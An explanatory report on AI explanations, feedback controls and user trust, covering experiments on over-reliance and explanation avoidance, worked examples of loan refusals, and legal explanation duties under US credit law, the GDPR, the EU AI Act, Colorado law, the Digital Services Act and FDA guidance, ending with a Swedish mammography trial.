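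These results seem to conflict with the 2020 finding that correcting a system lowers trust in it, but the tasks differed. People adjusted the predictions before they knew the students' true ranks, so each adjustment was a chance to prevent an error, whereas people who redrew boxes around faces were looking at an error that had already happened. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. A feature that draws attention to errors could therefore put people off even though it gives them control.

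The email experiment with the weak model is harder to reconcile with the photo experiment. People in both could see obvious errors, but feedback raised trust in the email experiment and lowered it in the photo experiment. The questions people were asked may explain part of the difference. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's email, and those who had given feedback expected an updated model. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether "the system performs reliably", which is more about its record so far. Someone could reasonably trust an updated model to sort the email while thinking that the system had not been reliable up to then.

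Only the forecasting experiments measured whether people chose to use the algorithm, and participants had money at stake. The other studies relied on ratings given after about 10 to 25 minutes of compulsory work. Office workers can usually ignore a feedback button, and those who do wouldn't experience the effort of correcting errors or the satisfaction of having a say.

### Feedback controls that change nothing

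*The Illusion of Control* reports an interview study and an online study of settings for social media feeds, some of which had no effect on the feed. People were more satisfied with their feeds when settings were present, whether or not the settings worked. They often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations.

This effect may be unreliable. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, treats such settings as a form of deceptive design, and its title indicates that the benefit to users can be weak. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports that, across 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people expect better outcomes unless it improved their chances. The two sets of findings are compatible, since people can enjoy having a setting without expecting much from it.

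Users can't easily tell whether a model is learning from their feedback. In the 2026 photo experiment, people whose system was supposedly learning rated the statement that it used their feedback correctly 4.7 out of 7 on average, though it never used any. In the text experiments, people thought the system had improved when it hadn't. A company could therefore put an inactive feedback button in its product and receive few complaints.

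Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether an illusion of control could make people use algorithms more without making the forecasts worse. In a commercial product, such an illusion would mislead users about something that affects their work. A clerk who believes the sorter learns from each thumbs-down has no reason to tell a supervisor about the misfiled cancellations, so the supervisor never adds the instruction that would fix them. The clerk may also stop checking for an error they think they have already reported.

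A feedback control can leave the model unchanged without misleading users, as long as they know what it does. The 2-point adjustment in the forecasting study had very little effect, but participants knew its limit and could see the result. Similarly, a thumbs-down button can simply send a report to the provider if the product tells users so. A control is misleading when its wording or design implies an effect it doesn't have, as when a message says "the assistant will remember this" and it won't. Controls with no visible effect can also frustrate people. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which users who felt the system had ignored their feedback were more frustrated than they would have been with no feedback option.

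### Explanations that make people accept wrong answers

Lower trust can be appropriate. A model that misfiles a quarter of emails deserves less trust than one that misfiles a twentieth, and the explanations in the email experiment helped people see how poorly the weak model performed. Over-reliance, or accepting wrong outputs, is a greater danger when people can't easily judge the outputs themselves.

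Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested how AI explanations affect the decisions of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The AI recommended passing or rejecting each proposal, sometimes with an explanation written by a language model. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the recommendations alone brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding explanations removed the improvement.

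The explanations had the strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. Which error matters more depends on the business. A company will eventually see a bad idea it funded fail, but it may never learn that an idea it rejected was good. The four experts' opinions are also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which innovations would have succeeded.

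These explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, whereas those in the email experiment made people more sceptical. The kind of explanation probably matters. A highlighted word such as "the" gives people an obvious reason to doubt a prediction about hockey, but a language model can write a fluent case for rejecting almost any proposal, including a good one. Similarly, in an experiment described earlier, users accepted an agent's wrong results because the steps looked reasonable.

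Questioning an AI model may not help users check its answer. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* mentions research in which professionals tried to check a model's output and the model produced more arguments for its answer. It may be safer for evaluators to record their own judgement before they read the model's recommendation.

### People who avoid explanations

People may also choose not to read an explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers for a lender that used an AI to predict who would fail to repay. They allocated a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI had classified as high risk. They could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of it.

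About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see explanations. Participants who earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid the loan were more likely than others to look at the risk score but less likely to look at the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race or gender. In one version that emphasised checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment.

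This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants seem to have been avoiding information that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable, not just extra reading. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, so those who skipped explanations missed information that might have changed their decisions.

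People can also undervalue explanations when they have no reason to avoid what the explanations would reveal. In a second experiment, participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

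After this news, participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation, though it should have become more valuable to them. If it showed that the gap had caused the label, they would know that the label was probably wrong. If the cause was something else, the certificate would be no reason to dismiss the warning. The amount increased only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning, in which case it rose by 23.7%.

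This result complicates the claim that business users want corrections more than explanations. Interviews and surveys can show what users ask for, but users may not realise when an explanation would help them make a better correction. For example, a clerk who knows that a customer has already paid may not think to ask whether the AI flagged the account because of an unpaid bill. A product could show the reason for the flag when the clerk is about to override it, even if the clerk hasn't asked.

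## Explanations the law requires for people affected by a decision

Loan applicants rejected by a bank's model and sellers suspended by an online marketplace have none of the controls that a business customer has, and they usually can't see the output they want to correct. They need reasons specific enough that they can contest the decision or correct the data behind it.

A general account of how the model works is little use for this. The loan applicant needs to know whether the bank had the right income, and the seller needs to know which listing broke which rule. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski wrote in 2019, "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) quotes Kaminski to support its argument that an explanation is only meaningful if people can use it. BEUC is a federation of consumer organisations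 that lobbied for one of the laws below, so it reads these rights broadly.

The table compares five sets of rules as they stood in December 2026. Colorado's rules take effect in January 2027, and the start date of Article 86 is open to dispute.

| Law | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | What the person can do next | Does the person get the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Lender to applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Dispute errors in a credit report, or sue over an inadequate notice | No |
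| EU data protection regulation | Organisation responsible for the data to the person it concerns | Which personal data it used, and how | Correct the data, contest the decision, ask for a human to intervene | No, but a court or regulator may see them |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a regulator | No |
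| Colorado's 2026 law | Organisation using the system to the consumer | The decision and the system's role in it | Correct the data, ask for human review | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting provider to the account holder | The facts, the rule, and any use of automation | Complain free of charge, go to an outside body or a court | No |

### A refused loan

Suppose an applicant earns $42,000 a year, has six years of credit history and owes $10,000, but a bank employee swaps two digits of the income and enters $24,000. The bank's model gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 4 for every year of credit history, and deducts 1 for every $1,000 of debt. The bank approves anyone with at least 90 points.

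With the wrong income, the score is 2 × 24 + 4 × 6 − 10 = 62, so the bank refuses the loan. With the right income, the score would be 2 × 42 + 4 × 6 − 10 = 98, and the bank would approve the loan. The bank could explain the refusal in several ways.

| Message to the applicant | What the applicant can infer | Reveals the wrong income? |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending criteria." | Nothing | No |
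| "Income 73%, length of credit history 20%, existing debt 7%." | Income counted most | No |
| "We would have approved the loan with an income of at least $38,000." | The bank thinks the income is below $38,000 | Yes |

The percentages come from comparing the applicant with people who barely qualify. Suppose those people average 70 points for income, 30 for credit history and −8 for debt. The applicant has 48, 24 and −10, falling short by 22, 6 and 2 points. Income accounts for 22 of the 30 missing points, or 73%. The list is accurate and identifies the right part of the application, but the applicant will probably conclude that $42,000 is too little and leave the error in the file.

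The third message works because it contains a number the applicant can compare with a payslip. The bank divides the 28 missing points by 2 points per $1,000, which gives $14,000, and adds this to the $24,000 it has on record to get $38,000. If it wrote "you would have needed $14,000 more", the applicant would add that to the real salary of $42,000 and conclude that the bank wanted $56,000. The bank could also truthfully write that it would have approved the loan with 13 years of credit history, which gives no hint that the income is wrong. So whether applicants can spot an error from a statement of what would have changed the result depends on which change the bank chooses and how it words it.

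Even the best version of such an explanation reveals only errors that changed the outcome. If the applicant really earned $30,000, a refusal based on a $38,000 threshold would look ordinary, and the applicant wouldn't notice that their income had been wrongly recorded as $24,000. That error wouldn't have affected this decision, but it might affect the next one.

The sentence "We used an annual income of $24,000" in the notice would let the applicant spot the mistake in either case, without explaining the model. The bank could list every fact if it had only three on file, but with several hundred, the applicant would need some idea of which ones to check, and the weighted list would help with that. The most useful notice would therefore combine the main reasons with the figures the bank used for them.

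Publishing the formula would also work here, since the applicant could enter the correct income and get 98. Few people could do that calculation for a commercial model that combines hundreds of inputs, and the formula alone would not show what the bank had entered.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant about a refusal, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give its specific principal reasons or let the applicant ask for them. Regulation B expressly rejects explanations such as "internal standards" or the failure to reach a qualifying score, so the first message in the table would be unlawful. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It allows lenders to choose the reasons by comparing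 the applicant with people who barely qualified, among other methods.

According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. So the bank could lawfully give "income" as its main reason without mentioning either the $24,000 or the $38,000, and the applicant could easily miss the error.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes Regulation B. Its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The agency also warned that techniques for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. This is difficult because different explanation methods can disagree about the same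 model, as they did in the tests on altered digits. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders can't pick a reason from the agency's sample checklist if it isn't the real one. For example, if a model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month and has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025.

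Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal. Congress put that duty in the Act, which has no exception for complicated models, and a circular only explains how the agency reads the law. A lender that can't explain a refusal still risks a lawsuit from the applicant, though a lawsuit from the CFPB is now less likely.

A bank that buys its model therefore needs more than a score from the supplier, because someone has to understand the model well enough to tell which factors actually lowered the score. The bank doesn't have to give applicants the model's weights.

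Under a separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency generally has 30 days to investigate. This process could correct a report that showed a repaid loan as unpaid, but not the swapped digits, which are in the bank's own file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the applicant no right to make the bank correct that error or reconsider the application, although a sensible bank would do both.

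### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. They can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They can also have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not the decision was automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency may therefore have to provide the explanation, even though the lender rejected the customer.

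For years lawyers disagreed about how much "meaningful information" a person could demand. The Court of Justice gave its fullest answer on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Knowing CK's credit score would have made the refusal harder to understand, because the score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

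An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to hand over.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Providing only the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

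If the bank had refused the loan in the EU through an automated decision, this standard would help the applicant much more than US law does. The bank would have to show that it used income and how. The applicant could also request a copy of the personal data on file, including the $24,000 figure, and have that figure corrected. It is less certain that the bank would have to disclose the $38,000 threshold, because the Court said only that such a disclosure could be appropriate.

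Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company raising this objection must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that a country's law can't deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

So a judge may see a model's internals even though the customer doesn't. Besides preserving secrecy, this could let a court with the algorithm, the data and a competent expert check whether an explanation is faithful or only plausible, which the customer can't do. But most people won't go to court over a €10 phone contract, and CK's case had to pass through several Austrian bodies before it reached Luxembourg.

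The GDPR may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One amendment would clarify that a company can sometimes automate a decision about a contract even if a human could have made it. This affects when companies may use automated decisions more than how they must explain them. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a digital-rights group that wants the whole package rejected, reported in March that governments had dropped several of the proposals the group considered most dangerous. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the governments still have to negotiate the final text, so the existing GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling continue to apply.

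### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation only when the decision is automated. If a loan officer seriously weighs a model's score against payslips and references, the bank can argue that a human made the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers such cases.

The European Commission's *Article 86*, the official text as amended to July 2026, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses are listed in Annex III and include credit scoring and hiring, but Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure category.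 It also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right.

The organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it, must explain the decision. A bank that bought its model must therefore get enough information from the supplier to explain decisions to its customers.

Article 86 doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision. BEUC argues that an explanation should include the specific data and how the organisation used it, and wants the Commission to issue guidelines saying so. Without them, a bank might think it enough to tell the applicant that its software had scored the application and that income was the main factor, which wouldn't help the applicant find the wrong figure. BEUC also wants organisations to explain such decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse to explain one.

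Under the AI Act, the person can then complain to a market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU rules. The authority might find that a bank had used the system improperly. But Article 86 gives the applicant no right to a new decision or corrected data, so they would still need the GDPR or national law for those. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendments of July 2026, several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that were due by August 2025.

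It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the general rule, under which the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions to that rule do not mention Article 86. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date for Article 86, but it appeared before the Act was amended.

That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. These sections contain the main duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight under Article 14, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. Read literally, Article 86 is already in force but covers a category that will not exist in law for another year. If an applicant invoked Article 86 today, the bank would probably dispute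 the claim.

The postponement could also leave many existing systems outside the Act. Under the amended transitional rules, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that kept its current model largely unchanged could argue that it never has to give explanations under Article 86. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

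### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

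Colorado's law covers software that materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. According to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the developer must give the business customer documentation on the system's intended uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations, and how to use it and review its outputs. The business customer must tell consumers when they are dealing with such a system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, send them a plain-language description of the system's role.

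The business customer gets the information it needs to use the product properly, much like the functional knowledge that Merlin's birdwatchers wanted, while the consumer gets the means to challenge one decision. Neither receives the model's weights. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that the consumer's notice must describe the decision and the system's role in it, explain how to ask for more information about the system and the data it used, and set out the rights to correct data and request human review.

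A notice can describe a system's role without giving the reason for a decision. For example, "Our software scored your application and an employee reviewed the score" describes the role but gives the applicant nothing to contest. The 2024 law would have required the principal reasons for a decision. How specific the new notices have to be will depend partly on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027.

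Colorado's other rights partly make up for this. The refused applicant could request the personal data the system had used, see the income figure of $24,000, have it corrected, and then ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration. This route works even if the notice is vague, but only for people who suspect an error and ask. The right to correction also covers only factually incorrect data. An applicant can prove an income with a payslip, but would find it much harder to prove that a predicted 12% risk of default was factually incorrect.

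Consumers can't sue under the new law itself. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation if that is possible. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations. A lender would need to check how far its duties under federal credit law replace those under the state law.

### Reasons for suspending an account

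People whose accounts are suspended usually care less about wrong data than about wrong evidence or a misapplied rule. Suppose a marketplace's software mistakes a pattern on a handmade bag for a fashion brand's logo, and the marketplace suspends the seller. If the seller is told only that they "violated our policies", they have nothing specific to dispute. If the marketplace names the listing, the brand and the rule against counterfeits, the seller can send in the original design.

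Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting provider must normally send users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, stops their payments or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, the legal ground or contract term, and why the content violates it. It must also disclose whether the provider used automated means to find the content or make the decision, and explain how to seek redress. The reasons must be as precise as the circumstances reasonably allow, so that the user can use those remedies effectively.

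A statement of what would have changed the result helps the loan applicant but is of little use to the seller. Whether or not the bag was counterfeit, the marketplace could truthfully write that the account would still be open if the seller had not listed the bag.

The seller then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse the suspension without undue delay if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, and it can't leave the decision to software alone. Small platforms generally don't have to run such a complaint system, but they must still give reasons. If the complaint fails, the seller can go to court or take the dispute to an independent body, which is certified by a national regulator but can't make a binding decision.

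These rules don't require the platform to show the seller how its software recognises logos, which the seller doesn't need to know in order to respond. The largest platforms must explain the design and logic of their algorithms to regulators who ask. As in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, EU law entitles the person who has to respond to the reasons for the decision, while the details of the system go to an authority that can examine them.

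### Reading appeal and reversal rates

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. US credit law has no similar requirement for lenders, so the public can't see how often a bank reverses a decision after an applicant points out a mistake.

A reversal rate describes only the decisions that people contest, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 accounts and 5,000 of the suspensions are wrong. Its reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong suspensions that reach them, and mistakenly reverse 2% of the correct ones. The table compares the results when the platform gives vague reasons and when it gives specific ones. All the figures are invented, and they assume that specific reasons encourage people with a good case to complain and discourage some of the others.

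| | Vague reasons | Specific reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended users who complain | 2,000 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Rightly suspended users who complain | 4,750 of 95,000 | 2,850 of 95,000 |
| Suspensions reversed | 1,895 | 2,757 |
| Share of complaints that succeed | 28% | 47% |
| Wrong suspensions that remain | 3,200 | 2,300 |

The platform's suspensions are wrong 5% of the time in both versions. More people got their accounts back when the reversal rate rose from 28% to 47%, but a journalist who saw the rise might conclude that moderation had got much worse. A low reversal rate could mean that the platform makes few mistakes, or that users can't tell what they are supposed to have done. As with thumbs ratings, the platform would need to check a random sample to find out which.

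A successful appeal corrects only a single case. A bank that received several complaints about mistyped incomes could prevent more of these errors, without changing the model, by checking each typed income against the payslip before scoring the application.

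## How the need for explanation differs between kinds of work

People who work with an AI system can usually overrule it, unlike a rejected loan applicant, but they first have to notice that an output is wrong. How much help they need depends on how easily they can check the output, how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and how often the same error recurs.

Ease of checking matters most for catching an error. The error's cost and reversibility determine whether checking has to happen before the output takes effect and how much checking is worthwhile, as in the earlier calculation of when to review an output. Its recurrence determines whether anyone should look for the cause. The ratings below are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

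| Work | Checking an output | Cost of an error | Undoing it | Recurrence | What helps the worker most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Easy for most lines, hard for a security flaw | Low before release, sometimes very high after | Easy until the code handles real data | Common within a project | Tests and a list of changes |
| Marketing text | Easy for tone, slower for facts | Usually low, high for a wrong price | Easy before sending, impossible after | Common for pet phrases and outdated claims | Sources, and a saved instruction |
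| Document processing | Easy with the page open | Low for one document, high for thousands | Usually possible | Very common, since layouts repeat | A highlight on the page, and a way to correct a whole batch |
| Fraud alerts | Hard, because the truth may emerge weeks later | High for missed fraud and for blocked customers | Possible for a blocked payment, rarely for stolen money | Common, but criminals change their methods | The facts behind the alert |
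| Medical diagnosis | Hard, and may take a biopsy or years of follow-up | Very high | Often impossible | Possible in every similar patient | Evidence of accuracy on similar patients, and time to form a view |

### When the factors conflict

In document processing, an error that hardly matters once can be expensive when it repeats. Suppose a company's software reads the amounts on 20,000 invoices a month. One supplier changes its layout, and the software starts to copy the total before tax. If this affects 600 invoices with an average tax of €15, the company underpays by €9,000 a month. A clerk who looked at one of these invoices would spot the mistake in seconds, but the company uses the software so that clerks don't have to check them. A box around the copied figure would show that it came from the "subtotal" line, and a supervisor who saw this on three invoices could guess that the new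 layout was causing the error. The supervisor needs to know where the figure came from, which is much simpler than knowing how the model reads a page.

Marketing text is easy to check but can be impossible to take back. Suppose a retailer emails 50,000 customers an offer of 40% off when the real discount is 14%. If 1,000 of them each place an order worth $50 before the discount and the retailer honours the offer, the error costs $13,000. The retailer should require someone to compare each draft with the price list before sending it, which takes about a minute. Finding out why the model wrote 40% is useful only if the cause, such as an old price list, would affect the next email too.

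Code can be harder to check than it looks. A line that inserts a customer's text directly into a database command may pass every ordinary test and still let an attacker read the whole database. If the tool's provider trains on acceptances, as Cursor does, a programmer who accepts the line also gives the provider the wrong signal. After an attack, the programmer can replace the line but can't recover the stolen data. A security scanner or a note on what the line does would help more than an explanation of why the model suggested it.

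Among the four kinds of office work, fraud alerts have the strongest case for an explanation, because an analyst often can't tell from a payment whether it is genuine. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its software flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the genuine ones. The analysts would get 800 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so only about 14% of alerts would be fraud. If an alert lists a reason, such as "new phone, first purchase abroad", instead of only a score of 87, the analyst has something to ask the customer about.

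The same kind of fraud can recur, so a bank has reason to retrain its fraud model quickly, but it also has reason to wait because mistakes are slow to surface. If an analyst wrongly releases a payment, the bank records it as genuine until the customer complains, perhaps weeks later, and a model retrained that evening would learn the mistake. Waiting for complaints makes the data more accurate, but the criminals may have moved on by then. The bank could add a temporary rule immediately, such as holding payments to one suspicious shop, and retrain the model once the complaints are in.

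### What people want from an explanation depends on its purpose

The best explanation for deciding about one payment may not be the best for changing the system. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 people with investment experience to rate 12 qualities of explanations from 1 to 5. Each specialist considered one of five systems, covering investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The investors, recruited through an online work platform, considered only the investment system. Before rating, they completed a short training task on each quality.

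Participants rated the qualities separately for each purpose. The table shows the two highest-rated qualities, including ties. "Open about limits" means the explanation includes the conditions under which it might not hold, and "stable" means similar cases get similar explanations.

| Purpose | Specialists | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model | Faithful (4.61), stable (4.27) | Not asked |
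| Judge what the system can do | Open about limits (4.40), shows uncertainty (4.29) | Easy to understand (4.28), personalised (4.28) |
| Decide on a case | Interactive (4.29), shows uncertainty (4.26) | Shows uncertainty (4.38), open about limits (4.38) |
| Adjust how the system behaves | Shows uncertainty (4.31), interactive (4.31) | Open about limits (4.44), faithful (4.38), shows uncertainty (4.38) |
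| Learn about the subject | Open about limits (4.23), faithful (4.20) | Stable (4.38), faithful (4.28) |
| Audit the model | Faithful (4.54), open about limits (4.43) | Faithful (4.78), open about limits (4.28) |

Many of the gaps are too small to mean much with so few people, but faithfulness clearly came first for auditing. Ease of understanding mattered less for adjusting a system than for deciding on a case. One specialist said that someone adjusting a system "has time to stop and think for a while". This fits the difference between single and recurring errors. A fraud analyst with a queue of alerts needs a few facts quickly, while the person who rewrites the fraud rules can spend an hour on a detailed explanation, because the change will affect thousands of payments.

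The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly between the five systems, which suggests that the purpose of an explanation may matter more than the industry. But only about seven specialists rated each system, too few to rule out real differences. All five systems also dealt with serious decisions, so the survey can't show whether people want the same things from a tool that drafts advertisements.

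Liao and colleagues also found that the specialists who design explanations and the investors who might use them had different priorities. Averaged over all purposes, investors rated personalisation at 3.88, while specialists rated it at 3.14. Both groups wanted explanations to convey uncertainty and their own limits, which the researchers say few existing methods do. These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks, and an explanation that people rate highly may not help them find errors.

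### Software whose advice a clinician can check

Medical diagnoses are hard to check, and errors can cause serious harm that often cannot be undone. US law treats some medical software differently depending on whether a clinician can review the basis of its advice. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency currently applies that law.

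Software that advises health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports the professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
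4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected. The FDA wants the most useful information first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded. It does not ask developers to show clinicians the model's weights, but it expects an adequate account of the underlying sources even when the software is complex or proprietary.

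Suppose software recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. If it displays "no antibiotics in the past year", a doctor who knows that the patient took some abroad last month can reject the recommendation or enter the missing treatment. The doctor doesn't need to know how the software weighs each fact to do this. The FDA uses a similar antibiotic tool as an example of software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

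Whether the FDA regulates software as a medical device can depend on how urgent the decision is. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may fall outside the device rules, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician with an urgent decision probably won't have time to review the basis for the advice. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which can make a clinician follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software raised no alarm.

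The FDA's 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under the third criterion, and the revised guidance moved it to the fourth. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the move leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged, and developers still don't know exactly when a decision counts as time-critical. For example, a tool that flags a dangerous trend over three days could be hard to classify.

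Software that fails a criterion is a device, and the FDA can require evidence of its safety and effectiveness before it goes on sale. For slower, simpler advice, the clinician's ability to check its basis therefore replaces some of the regulator's checking. A program used to look for tumours in X-rays remains a device however well its output is explained, because it analyses images.

### What radiologists saw in the Swedish mammography trial

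The largest trial of AI in breast screening shows how clinicians can work with a model that gives them little explanation. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

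Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. For every 1,000 women screened, doctors later diagnosed 1.55 cancers that screening had not detected in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. That 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

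The percentages come from counts of cancers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers found at screening in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The later rates correspond to about 82 and 93 further cancers, so screening found 338 of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the standard group. Finding tumours that would never have caused harm would also raise the percentage found at screening. The AI group had more early, non-invasive cancers, but none of the increase was in the lowest-grade ones.

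The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists could see the score in their list of examinations and beside the images.

For examinations scored 8 to 10, the software could also circle suspicious areas and give each a score of up to 98. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that they limited the marks to these examinations, about 30% of the expected total, to avoid distracting radiologists or causing false alarms. The marks were initially turned off, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the images themselves.

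The radiologists knew the software's risk score for an examination before they started, but not which areas it had marked. The researchers wanted the score to make them more alert with high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. The marks then gave them a chance to notice something they had missed. In one case, a mark drew attention to a small mass that turned out to be a 5-millimetre cancer. A mark shows a radiologist where to look but not how the software arrived at its rating, and the radiologist can judge the spot without knowing that.

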